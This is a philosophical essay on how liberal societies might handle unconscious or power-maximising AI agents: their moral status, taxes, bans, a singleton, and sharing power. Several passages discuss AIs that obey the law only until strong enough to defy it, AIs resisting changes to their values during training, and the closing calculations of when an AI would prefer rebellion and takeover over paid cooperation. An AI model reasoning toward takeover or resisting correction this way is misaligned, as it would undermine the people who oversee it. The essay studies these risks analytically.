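It is hard to say what wanting involves. If wanting something is only a tendency to act in ways you expect to bring it about, then Microsoft wants things, and the argument would give Microsoft moral status. Mogensen therefore prefers a stricter account, on which wanting something involves a positive emotion towards it. This explains how a man can go to a dull meeting on purpose and still not want to be there. The argument then works only if there can be emotions that nobody feels. Mogensen's example is a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles an hour. He concentrates so hard on stopping the car that he may notice his terror only afterwards, when he finds his nails dug into the wheel. Even if he was terrified without feeling it, he is normally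 conscious, so his case is weak evidence about whether a machine that is never conscious could have emotions.

A better argument for tolerance is based on respect rather than benefit. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's distinction between caring about others' welfare and respecting their authority to run their own lives, even when they run them badly. Most liberal norms are about respect. Maria's neighbours must leave her stamps alone even if she would be happier without them. Mogensen argues that there could be agents who direct their own lives although nothing is good or bad for them, and that we would owe them this respect. He accepts that, on some plausible views, an agent has to be conscious to direct its own life in the relevant sense.

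Semler (2025) adds in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an agent can act, have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. If she is right, the neighbour might keep its promises because it understands why promises matter, and not only to avoid being taken to court. *Artificial Persons* (2026) warns that people who look only for sentience may give rational AIs a lower status than they deserve.

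It still seems odd to protect someone's authority over a life that nobody experiences. The law protects a company's warehouse mainly for the sake of the company's owners, workers and customers. Bostrom observes that people close a company without regret when it no longer serves any sentient creature. A machine that owns property on nobody's behalf is like a company with no owners, workers or customers. We still have good reasons to respect its property when doing so takes little from conscious beings, including the chance that we are wrong about whether it is conscious, but those reasons would be much weaker if it had bought all the food that conscious beings need.

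### The last person sells her orchard

Suppose Ruth, the last conscious being anywhere, owns an orchard. A company run by machines that aren't conscious wants the land for a factory and offers her a generous price and the right to stay for the rest of her life. She accepts and spends several happy years there. After she dies, the company cuts down the trees. Courts continue to enforce contracts between machines, and the machines go on to settle the galaxies.

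Humanity could die out without a disaster. If women had about 1.4 children each, each generation would be about a third smaller than the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 56 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. Every group would have to shrink, including those now growing, such as the Amish, but every couple could be happy with the size of its family.

The four-premise argument used to defend the sect also implies that nobody has wronged Ruth or anyone else. The strict version of Locke's proviso would have required the machines to leave some galaxies for latecomers, but that objection no longer applies after Ruth's death because there are no human latecomers.

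Philosophers with a person-affecting view hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. The sale was good for Ruth. The people who might have lived after her never existed, so they lost nothing, and the machines feel nothing. On this view, nothing bad has happened. Philosophers with an impersonal view judge an outcome by what it contains, whether or not anyone is worse off. They can agree that nobody has wronged anybody and still think that nearly everything of value has been lost.

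A person-affecting philosopher might say that the end of all music harms any of Ruth's ancestors who wanted people to make music for ever, if events after their deaths can harm them. But then the end of music would be bad only because they had wanted it to continue, and nothing would have been lost if they had stopped caring. This seems to badly underestimate the loss. The philosopher can fairly reply that we are picturing the silent universe as if we were there to be sad about it. The impersonal view also has an awkward consequence, because it seems to give Ruth's ancestors a reason to have children whom none of them wanted.

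Some people would find value in what remained. Chalmers mentions the common environmental view that trees matter in their own right, and someone who accepts it might value a machine civilisation in the same way. Delon argues in *Agential value* that agency is enough for things to go well or badly for a being. If he is right, the machines may be flourishing, and Bostrom's society has inhabitants whose lives can go well. But if Mogensen is right only about respect, the universe could be full of agents whom it would be wrong to rob, even though none of their lives were good for them.

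### Which liberals can count the loss

Nozick's theory covers who is entitled to what, and under it Ruth's buyer is entitled to the orchard. Nozick's followers can still call the outcome a tragedy and spend their own money to prevent it, but they can't make other people pay.

Liberals who allow coercion only to prevent harm to others have a similar problem, unless they count the absence of future people as a harm. Each step on the way to Ruth is a private decision, such as having one child or selling a house, and none has an obvious victim.

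Rawls leaves a little more room. He thought each generation should save enough for the next to maintain just institutions, although this doesn't require there to be a next generation. He also thought government could legitimately concern itself with the orderly reproduction of society over time. That could justify helping parents long before Ruth was born, but his aim was to keep a just society going, a much smaller aim than filling the galaxies with conscious life.

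Perfectionist liberals think the state may encourage good ways of life as long as people remain free to choose others. This leaves them freer than other liberals to say openly that a world with music lovers in it is better than one without.

Liberals who want the state to be neutral between ways of life could argue that it may still protect consciousness, because almost every citizen's way of life depends on it. Mormons and noise musicians disagree about how to live, but both ways of life need somebody to experience them. This is a good argument while all the citizens are conscious. Once machines that aren't conscious become citizens, they could object that the government is taking sides, since their way of life doesn't depend on consciousness. If they were also a majority of voters, they could lawfully end the protection.

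Carlsmith argues that unless the universe happens to favour love, joy and beauty, they will last only if agents who care about them have enough power to keep them going.

### Whether competition would remove consciousness

Talking to Patel, Carlsmith described two views of consciousness. It may be an accident of how human brains evolved, so other minds could do the same work without it and most clever minds would feel nothing. Or it may come with abilities that nearly any sophisticated mind would have, such as a concept of itself and thoughts about its own thoughts. He doesn't know which view is right.

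Competition favours agents for what they do and how few resources they need to run. If experience affects neither, competition will not select for or against it, and whether it survives will depend on what else changes. If experience uses any extra resources, it could disappear quickly. Suppose two kinds of software mind start in equal numbers and copy themselves every day, and the conscious kind produces 0.1% fewer copies because experience uses some computing power. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the other kind will outnumber it by roughly 22,000 to one.

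*On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) argues that animals need awareness of their experience because of their evolutionary history, but that engineers could build machines without it, however intelligent the machines are. Experienced drivers offer some support, since driving takes much less of their attention than it did when they were learning. But this shows only that people can do familiar tasks with less awareness. A competitor that keeps meeting new problems might still need whatever people use to learn.

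Consciousness might also be a by-product. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen, and the colour needn't have helped our ancestors survive. *On the evolution of phenomenal consciousness* (2011) considers the similar possibility that evolution retained certain neural mechanisms and consciousness came along with them, but argues against by-product explanations. If consciousness is a by-product of those neural mechanisms, machines that work differently may lack it.

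However, *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) points out that engineers can't simply stick to unconscious machines if conscious ones work much better. Consciousness might help by making information available to the whole system, or by helping an agent learn to care about what happens to it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested that effective learning may even require suffering. If so, competition could preserve consciousness in its most unpleasant form, which might be worse than losing it. But *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a conscious system with no negative feelings, or no model of itself, wouldn't suffer.

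The most direct evidence comes from simulated evolution. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) describes experiments with "animats", simple simulated creatures whose brains evolved over 60,000 generations to get through mazes. The better adapted an animat was, the higher its brain scored on integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. Tononi and Koch identify consciousness with integrated information, so they conclude that evolution favours conscious creatures.

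Someone who rejects that identification will conclude only that well-connected brains are good at mazes. If the identification is correct, consciousness depends on a machine's physical wiring and not on the program it runs, so an ordinary computer might have almost none, however intelligent its software. Even if evolution favoured consciousness in animals, an economy of ordinary computers could then remove it.

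Experts disagree even about whether machines could be conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22% rejected or leaned against it. These opinions about what is possible are little evidence of what competition would favour.

It would also be hard to tell whether competition had favored agents without consciousness. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) explains that different theories point to different signs of consciousness, and that nobody has settled whether those signs mean the same thing in an AI. Even if every successful AI had a model of itself, that wouldn't be enough to show that they had experiences. Levy (2024) distinguishes subjective experience from kinds of consciousness defined by what they do, such as self-consciousness,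 which a machine might have because of how it was built. Asking the outsourcers wouldn't help much either. If they lost their experience gradually, they might still report that everything felt normal, because a language module would be producing the reports.

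## Whom a liberal order may restrain, and by what means

People who expect to lose most of the future to a sect devoted to paperclips, or to machines that feel nothing, will want to stop them. Whether stopping them is permissible depends on the kind of rival, but writers often apply the word "uncooperative" to agents that have little in common.

The sect obeys the law and will keep obeying it, but it doesn't care what happens to the rest of us. An opportunist obeys the law only while it is too weak to break it safely. A power maximiser wants to grow for the sake of growing and treats the law as one more obstacle. A sadist wants others to suffer. An aggressor is already robbing or killing people.

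Of these, only the aggressor has necessarily crossed a boundary. Its victims and anyone helping them may use as much force as it takes to stop the attack. The sect is entitled to the same freedom that Maria has with her stamps. A sadist may think what he likes, but the police may stop him if he hurts anyone, including a mind he has created. Carlsmith notes that sadists aren't necessarily good competitors, so a society has less reason to fear that they will outgrow it.

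Opportunists and power maximisers are harder cases, because they may do nothing wrong until nobody can stop them. The law can judge agents by what they do, what they want or how powerful they are. Liberals mostly judge conduct and distrust inquiries into values, but they have always limited power as well. Constitutions limit how long a president may serve, and competition authorities block some mergers, without proof that the president or company would behave badly. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith observes that people have never shared a single set of values. They live together partly because checks on power mean they don't have to find out what each would do as a dictator.

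### When tolerance may end

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for restraining the enemies of tolerance in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a tolerant society won't defend itself against the intolerant, they will destroy it and tolerance with it. In the same passage, which Conversational Leadership's *paradox of tolerance* reprints, he called it unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check. He claimed a right to use force because the intolerant may refuse to argue at all, and may teach their followers to answer arguments with "their fists or pistols". People often cite the note in favour of banning hateful opinions, but *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* denies that Popper was advocating censorship and points out that he barely returned to the subject.

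The same note contains an older paradox that Popper traced to Plato, as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* shows. If nobody restrains anybody, a bully is free to enslave the meek, so complete freedom leaves most people with very little. This is a good argument for police and courts. But neither paradox gives a reason to use force against the paperclip sect, which argues politely, enslaves nobody, and wins by following the rules that Popper worried others would abolish.

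Rawls, in a section of *A Theory of Justice* on tolerating the intolerant, considered a religious sect that would suppress all other religions if it could. He thought its members couldn't complain if others treated them intolerantly, because they would do the same. Even so, he argued, others may restrict the sect only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security or the institutions that protect everyone's liberty are in danger.

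Rawls expected this to be rare, because people who benefit from fair institutions tend to grow attached to them. He allowed that a sect might start so strong, or grow so fast, that its members had no time to change, and said that philosophy alone couldn't resolve that dilemma. Digital minds could be such a case. If their population doubled every month while everyone else's stayed the same, they would go from 1% of the total to half in less than seven months.

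In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had emigrated after the Nazis took power, argued that fascists had used free speech, free assembly and elections to destroy all three. He called on democracies to become "militant" in their own defence. Some of the measures he discussed, such as bans on private armies, restrict what a movement does and so go less far than banning a party for its aims.

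Germany's post-war constitution allows its Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to undermine the democratic order, and the court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD because it found that nothing suggested the party could achieve its aims, though it found those aims unconstitutional. The court now considers a party's power as well as its values, which is close to what Rawls recommended.

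This is a sensible test for parties that grow slowly. But a court that waits until a group is dangerous must rule before the group becomes powerful enough to ignore it, and the NPD case took about three years. The digital minds described above would grow from a harmless minority to a majority before the first hearing. Acting earlier is also dangerous, because governments that want to stay in power can easily describe their rivals as enemies of democracy.

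### Threats that nobody has carried out

The law of self-defence generally lets people use force only against an attack that is under way or about to begin, and only if nothing milder would work. In the 1840s, after British forces had destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, the American statesman Daniel Webster stated a strict version of this rule for states. He said the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

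The philosopher Michael Walzer thought this too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may strike first if an enemy clearly intends to harm it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. But he rejected wars fought only to stop a rival from growing stronger. Fearon's example showed why a side that expects to weaken may be tempted to attack early, but on Walzer's view that temptation doesn't justify the attack.

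An opportunist can easily escape Walzer's test, because it hides its intentions and its preparations look like ordinary business. Suppose a thousand AI agents have all kept the law so far, but ten plan to break it once they are strong enough. Investigators have a screening method that identifies nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 honest agents. If the government shuts down every flagged agent, it will shut down eleven honest agents for each opportunist.

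The same test could justify milder restrictions. A government could keep flagged agents away from weapons and power stations, much as it refuses security clearance to some people who have committed no crime. Honest agents that were flagged would lose some opportunities but keep their liberty. The government could also make sure that no agent, flagged or not, gained enough power to defy the courts. This is the usual liberal answer to opportunists. The government wouldn't need to know an agent's intentions, but it would have to limit the agent's power before anyone had a particular complaint against it.

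### Guaranteed shares

A government could let the paperclip sect outcompete everyone else and still prevent the others' share of wealth from disappearing. Suppose the sect's wealth grows at an annual rate a and everyone else's at a lower rate b. Each year the government taxes the sect and gives the others enough money to keep their share of all wealth at a fraction g.

If total wealth is 1, the sect owns 1 − g and earns (1 − g)a in a year. Keeping the others' share at g costs g(1 − g)(a − b). Dividing the cost by the sect's income gives the tax rate:

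g(a − b)/a

The table assumes that the others' wealth grows by 2% a year before the transfer, that the sect reinvests all its income and that the tax doesn't slow it down.

| Share guaranteed to everyone else | Tax on the sect's income if it grows by 5% a year | Tax if it grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 47% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

As long as the others' wealth isn't shrinking, the tax rate never exceeds the share of wealth the tax guarantees them. So a modest guarantee costs the winners very little, even if they grow extremely fast. The tax also doesn't depend on anyone's conduct or values, since the same rule would apply to a group that spent its money on music. Nozick's followers would still object that the government was taking what the sect had justly earned. The bigger practical problem is that the sect has to keep paying after it has become strong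 enough to refuse. Carlsmith's sect would keep paying, but an opportunist would stop as soon as it could.

Bostrom suggests taxing minds that outsource their thinking and subsidising those that remain conscious and playful. He prefers this to banning outsourcing because many tasks are done best that way, and society would lose the benefits. He rejects the objection that this props up the unfit, arguing that a society's laws partly determine which agents are fit, so there is no neutral contest for the subsidy to distort. This answers the objection, but the tax still favours one way of life over another, and officials would have to decide which minds were conscious.

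Paying every agent an equal dividend would avoid that decision, but an agent that doubled its numbers ten times would collect 1,024 dividends. Bostrom points out that any programme that guaranteed digital minds a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. The government would have to limit copying or give each original agent and its copies one fixed sum to share.

People could also lose a guaranteed share by selling it. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave many Alaska Natives shares in new companies that owned land, and barred them from selling the shares for twenty years. Congress later extended the bar unless a company's shareholders voted to lift it. Liberals accept a similar ban on selling votes, no matter how poor the voter is or how good the offer.

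Such a rule applies whatever the buyer wants, but it burdens the people it protects. It would have stopped Ruth from selling her orchard, although the sale made her last years happier. A more flexible version would let people spend each year's dividend as they liked and forbid them only to sell future dividends. Either version would only prevent sales, so the retired teacher could still have lost her plot to the land tax.

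### Limits on growth and new territory

Taxes correct agents' shares after they have earned them, whereas a cap on claims to unowned territory would limit those shares in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other body in space, though lawyers dispute whether companies may own what they mine there.

If no group may claim more than 5% of the galaxies, the paperclip sect can split into twenty groups. Competition authorities deal with such evasion by looking for common owners and secret agreements. But twenty copies of one program might need neither, because they want the same thing and would reach the same conclusions separately. To treat them as a single group, a regulator would have to look at their values, which would turn a rule about size into a rule about what agents want. Applying the cap to each individual instead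 brings back the problem of copying.

Carlsmith also mentions limits on reproduction, military forces and technological progress. These would restrict everyone to guard against a few. A family that wanted a fifth child, or a laboratory close to curing a disease, would have to stop because someone else might use the same freedom to take over. Heavier limits also give law-abiding people more to gain from evading them, and require the authorities to watch everyone more closely.

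### Bans on creating certain agents

Since power maximisers are the main reason for these limits, Carlsmith considers forbidding people to create such agents. The ban would involve judging values, which liberals usually avoid, but it wouldn't punish anyone for their values.

In *On the abolition of man* (2024), Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. A bystander diverts it to a second button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. This differs from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain, because Alice doesn't exist. Similarly, a ban on building power maximisers restricts developers but leaves no existing agent worse off because of its values.

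The developers could reply that liberals let parents raise children in almost any faith. But parents can't decide exactly what their children will want, and the children can leave. A developer who can choose a very powerful agent's goals, and chooses endless expansion, is doing something closer to building a weapon.

The case is different once the agent exists. Carlsmith compares the harsher versions of this remedy to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also asks when you may change an existing agent's mind. Suppose a Nazi is about to shoot five children and you can stop him only with a dart that makes him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it, because you would also be allowed to kill him to save them. But you may not fire it at a peaceful neighbour who stacks paperclips in her garden.

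The same distinction applies to AIs that matter morally. Changing an AI's values to stop it from attacking people may be justified if no safer and more peaceful way exists. Carlsmith thinks it is much harder to justify changing an AI's values merely to make it a better servant, especially if the AI wants to stay as it is.

A ban is also hard to define. Someone at Carlsmith's 2025 talk pointed out that nobody will build a pure power maximiser at first, and that the early agents will value power somewhat more than they should, as many companies and politicians already do. Carlsmith replied that the same remedies would apply to them, but a law has to set a limit, and competitors will stay just within it.

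Bostrom thinks bans can help only as an extra measure. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure, outsource their thinking and make many copies of themselves if it gave them an advantage, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He does support laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values, where the danger is clear and prevention is fairly cheap.

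### A single authority

Taxes, caps and bans need someone who can enforce them. Bostrom's answer is a singleton. Because it has no outside rivals, it wouldn't fall behind, as a single country might, by protecting things that lower output.

A singleton could be a world government, but Bostrom's examples also include a stable alliance of leading powers, a benevolent superintelligent machine and a moral code that people everywhere follow and enforce. If it kept the ability to step in later, a singleton could leave people free to experiment and intervene only when something threatened its basic laws. It might restrict what some agents may own, subsidise conscious life or forbid the creation of the most dangerous agents. Whether it judges agents by their conduct, values or power depends on the laws it enforces.

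Enforcing those laws across space is hard because a settlement a million light-years away can't receive an order for a million years. Bostrom suggests giving all settlers a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. The singleton could delay settling distant space until it knew how to do this reliably.

The obvious risk of a singleton is that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. People have escaped bad governments by moving abroad, and foreign armies have overthrown some of the worst. Neither could happen under a world dictatorship that also controlled what its citizens wanted. Bostrom acknowledges this risk, and he treats whether a singleton is needed in the long run as a separate question from what anyone should campaign for now.

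Carlsmith also lists less dramatic ways a central authority could fail. It could be incompetent, or it could act like a guild and keep newcomers out to protect its members. It could also make the whole world alike and end exploration and learning. He doubts that anyone knows whether such control is possible, since agents compete at many levels at once, including inside the authority. People who support more central control tend to imagine the version they would choose, but they may get a different one.

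Suppose, for illustration, that a well-run singleton would lead to a future worth 100, unrestrained competition to a future worth 30, and a failed singleton to stagnation worth 0. Then a singleton is the better bet if it has more than a 30% chance of turning out well. If failure instead means a permanent tyranny worth −100, the chance has to exceed 65%, because 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 100 = 30.

The figure for unrestrained competition matters as much as the others, and Carlsmith thinks people may set it too low. Power maximisers would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and defeat one another. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem, with new strategies constantly replacing old ones. He suggests that some people might admire this world and others find it horrifying,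 as they do with nature today.

Carlsmith still thinks such a world would plausibly be very bad, so we shouldn't simply let it happen. He concludes that the best futures would need considerable restraint on competition, at least against power maximisers, despite the risks. An audience member objected that a civilisation that had restrained itself could lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose to fully developed power maximisers, but guessed that life is so rare that we may never meet any.

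### Influencing what later generations want

Bostrom's settlers would obey because someone had built them to. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis attacked this kind of plan in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's growing power over nature is really some people's power over others, especially that of earlier generations over later ones. Eventually one generation would learn to shape human nature itself, and a small group within it, whom he called the Conditioners, would decide what everyone after them wanted. Lewis described this as "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

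Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought they did so under a moral law that also bound them. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The Conditioners no longer believe in such a law, so he compared them to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis concluded that rulers can only be tyrants, and those who obey them slaves, unless people believe in objective values.

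Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, partly because some people alive now could end up in the Conditioners' position. But he thinks Lewis makes two mistakes. First, Lewis treats creating Bob instead of Alice as the same as forcing Alice to become Bob. Second, Lewis assumes there is a fixed amount of freedom, so that whatever an earlier generation decides leaves less for a later one. Bob can consider paperclips for as long as he likes and then choose joy. His creator predicted this choice but didn't force it. Bob would be no freer if chance had given him the same brain.

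These are good replies to the claim that shaping later generations is always tyranny, but they don't show that shaping them is harmless. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. No copy objects, yet this still looks like tyranny over the future. He also admits that developers don't create an AI's values in one step. Training changes a system repeatedly, and an early version might object to later changes, which would make training more like rewiring Alice.

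He thinks leaving everything to nature wouldn't avoid the problem, because nature has produced cancer and parasitic wasps as readily as the things we love. He wants our civilisation to become much wiser before it does anything irreversible, and he doesn't think even very clever AI advisers would make us ready to decide quickly.

Persuasion is the least coercive way to influence what others want, because it leaves them free to refuse. Carlsmith would welcome someone trying to change his moral views with thought experiments, but would strongly object if they did it by editing his brain. He thinks it matters whether people consent, understand what they are getting into and can walk away. But a very skilful persuader could technically meet these conditions while leaving listeners little real choice.

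Setting an example may work even when argument fails. Oligo, a commenter on Carlsmith's Clippy essay, thinks a human paperclip enthusiast would probably still care about friends and comfort, and expects human movements to drift back towards ordinary human values over the generations. Oligo thinks that even if the Nazis had conquered the world with the technology of their time, their descendants would eventually have looked back on them with horror. This is some reason for patience with the sect, whose grandchildren might lose interest in its cause. But it doesn't apply to an AI that can copy its goals exactly, or help the people who would suffer in the meantime.

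### Whether to share power with agents of other values

People can choose among these remedies only while they have enough power to impose them. Wei Dai argued for keeping that power and perhaps sharing it later. Carlsmith objected that a few programmers could use the same argument to exclude the rest of humanity. His example comes from Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on it. Someone has to decide whose wishes the AI starts from. Carlsmith thinks that, unless we favour our own species for its own sake, the main reasons for including all of humanity also apply to AIs that already live among us.

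Wei Dai answers that the two cases differ. Programmers who excluded everyone else would be taking power from people who have it and would fight to keep it, whereas including AIs, as he understands Carlsmith, means giving them power they don't yet have.

This difference may not last. If AIs come to own companies and run ministries, excluding them will also mean taking power from agents who have it, and they too may fight back. So Wei Dai's reply weakens as AIs gain influence.

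Mishka, another commenter, asked why our descendants should be better at moral philosophy than AIs. Wei Dai said he would reconsider if AIs showed that they could make real progress in it rather than just persuade people. He thought they had seemed better at technology so far. He added that morality might be partly subjective, in which case AIs could reason perfectly and still reach conclusions that were wrong for us.

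Tamsin Leake suggested that the programmers could take power first and then, after long reflection, decide to defer to others. Wei Dai replied that many idealists in history had refused to give up power once they had it, and that anyone sure they would share it later might as well share it at the start. This is a strong argument against letting the programmers take power first. It is also a problem for his own proposal, because humanity might become just as reluctant to share with AIs after keeping everything for a million years.

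Leake also suggested giving each agent the influence it would have had if nobody had seized power unfairly. A paperclip maximiser would get some paperclips, though fewer than if it had killed everyone. The idea is attractive, but people would have to agree on what a fair history would have looked like.

A reader of Carlsmith's earlier essay doubts that sharing the world with more agents who have different values is bad for us. If it were, population growth would be bad too, since each new person has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. The reader adds that this holds only if the newcomers aren't warlike and don't unite against us. Carlsmith doesn't think good values need to control everything, as long as they have enough power to survive. But even without a dictator, a world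 divided among many paperclip makers and staple makers could have no place for us.

### Making cooperation pay

An AI that expects to get nothing from cooperating has little to lose by rebelling. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore proposes paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money on whatever they value, subject to some vetting. Payment depends on conduct, so an AI that wants paperclips can earn as much as one that wants to help.

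The amount depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and two galaxies are worth exactly twice as much to it as one. Then it will cooperate only for more than half the universe. People couldn't afford this, and the AI would have little reason to believe the offer. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its main example is an AI that values w dollars at

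u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This value rises quickly at first but never reaches 1, so the AI can't value even the whole universe at more than 1. Rebelling with a 50% chance of success is then worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It will cooperate if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds if x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Paid as a continuing wage, that comes to roughly ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying much more, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may deserve it.

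The figures depend on training that may not work. Even if the training works, the AI has to believe that it will be paid, which is difficult because developers control nearly everything an AI sees and often test it with fake offers. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests building up a long record of real payments, and perhaps setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay. Keeping the sums small also makes the promise easier to believe, because the AI can see that developers would gain little by breaking it.

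It is also uncomfortable to deliberately create an agent that will settle for ten cents a day. Lewis would have compared its makers to the poultry-keeper. Carlsmith's reply about Bob applies only if the AI is glad to exist with the attitudes its makers gave it. He lists the possibility that it won't be glad as one of the main risks of creating new minds.

No wage would deter an AI that was almost certain its rebellion would succeed. If it thought rebelling had a 99% chance of success and a promise of payment only a 95% chance of being honoured, it would prefer rebelling to even an unlimited salary. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this and proposes making offers to earlier, weaker systems, which could be paid to reveal that they have the wrong goals and to help make their successors safe. The offers would also fail with a power maximiser that valued every additional galaxy as much as the first,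 since it would refuse anything less than its expected winnings from a rebellion.
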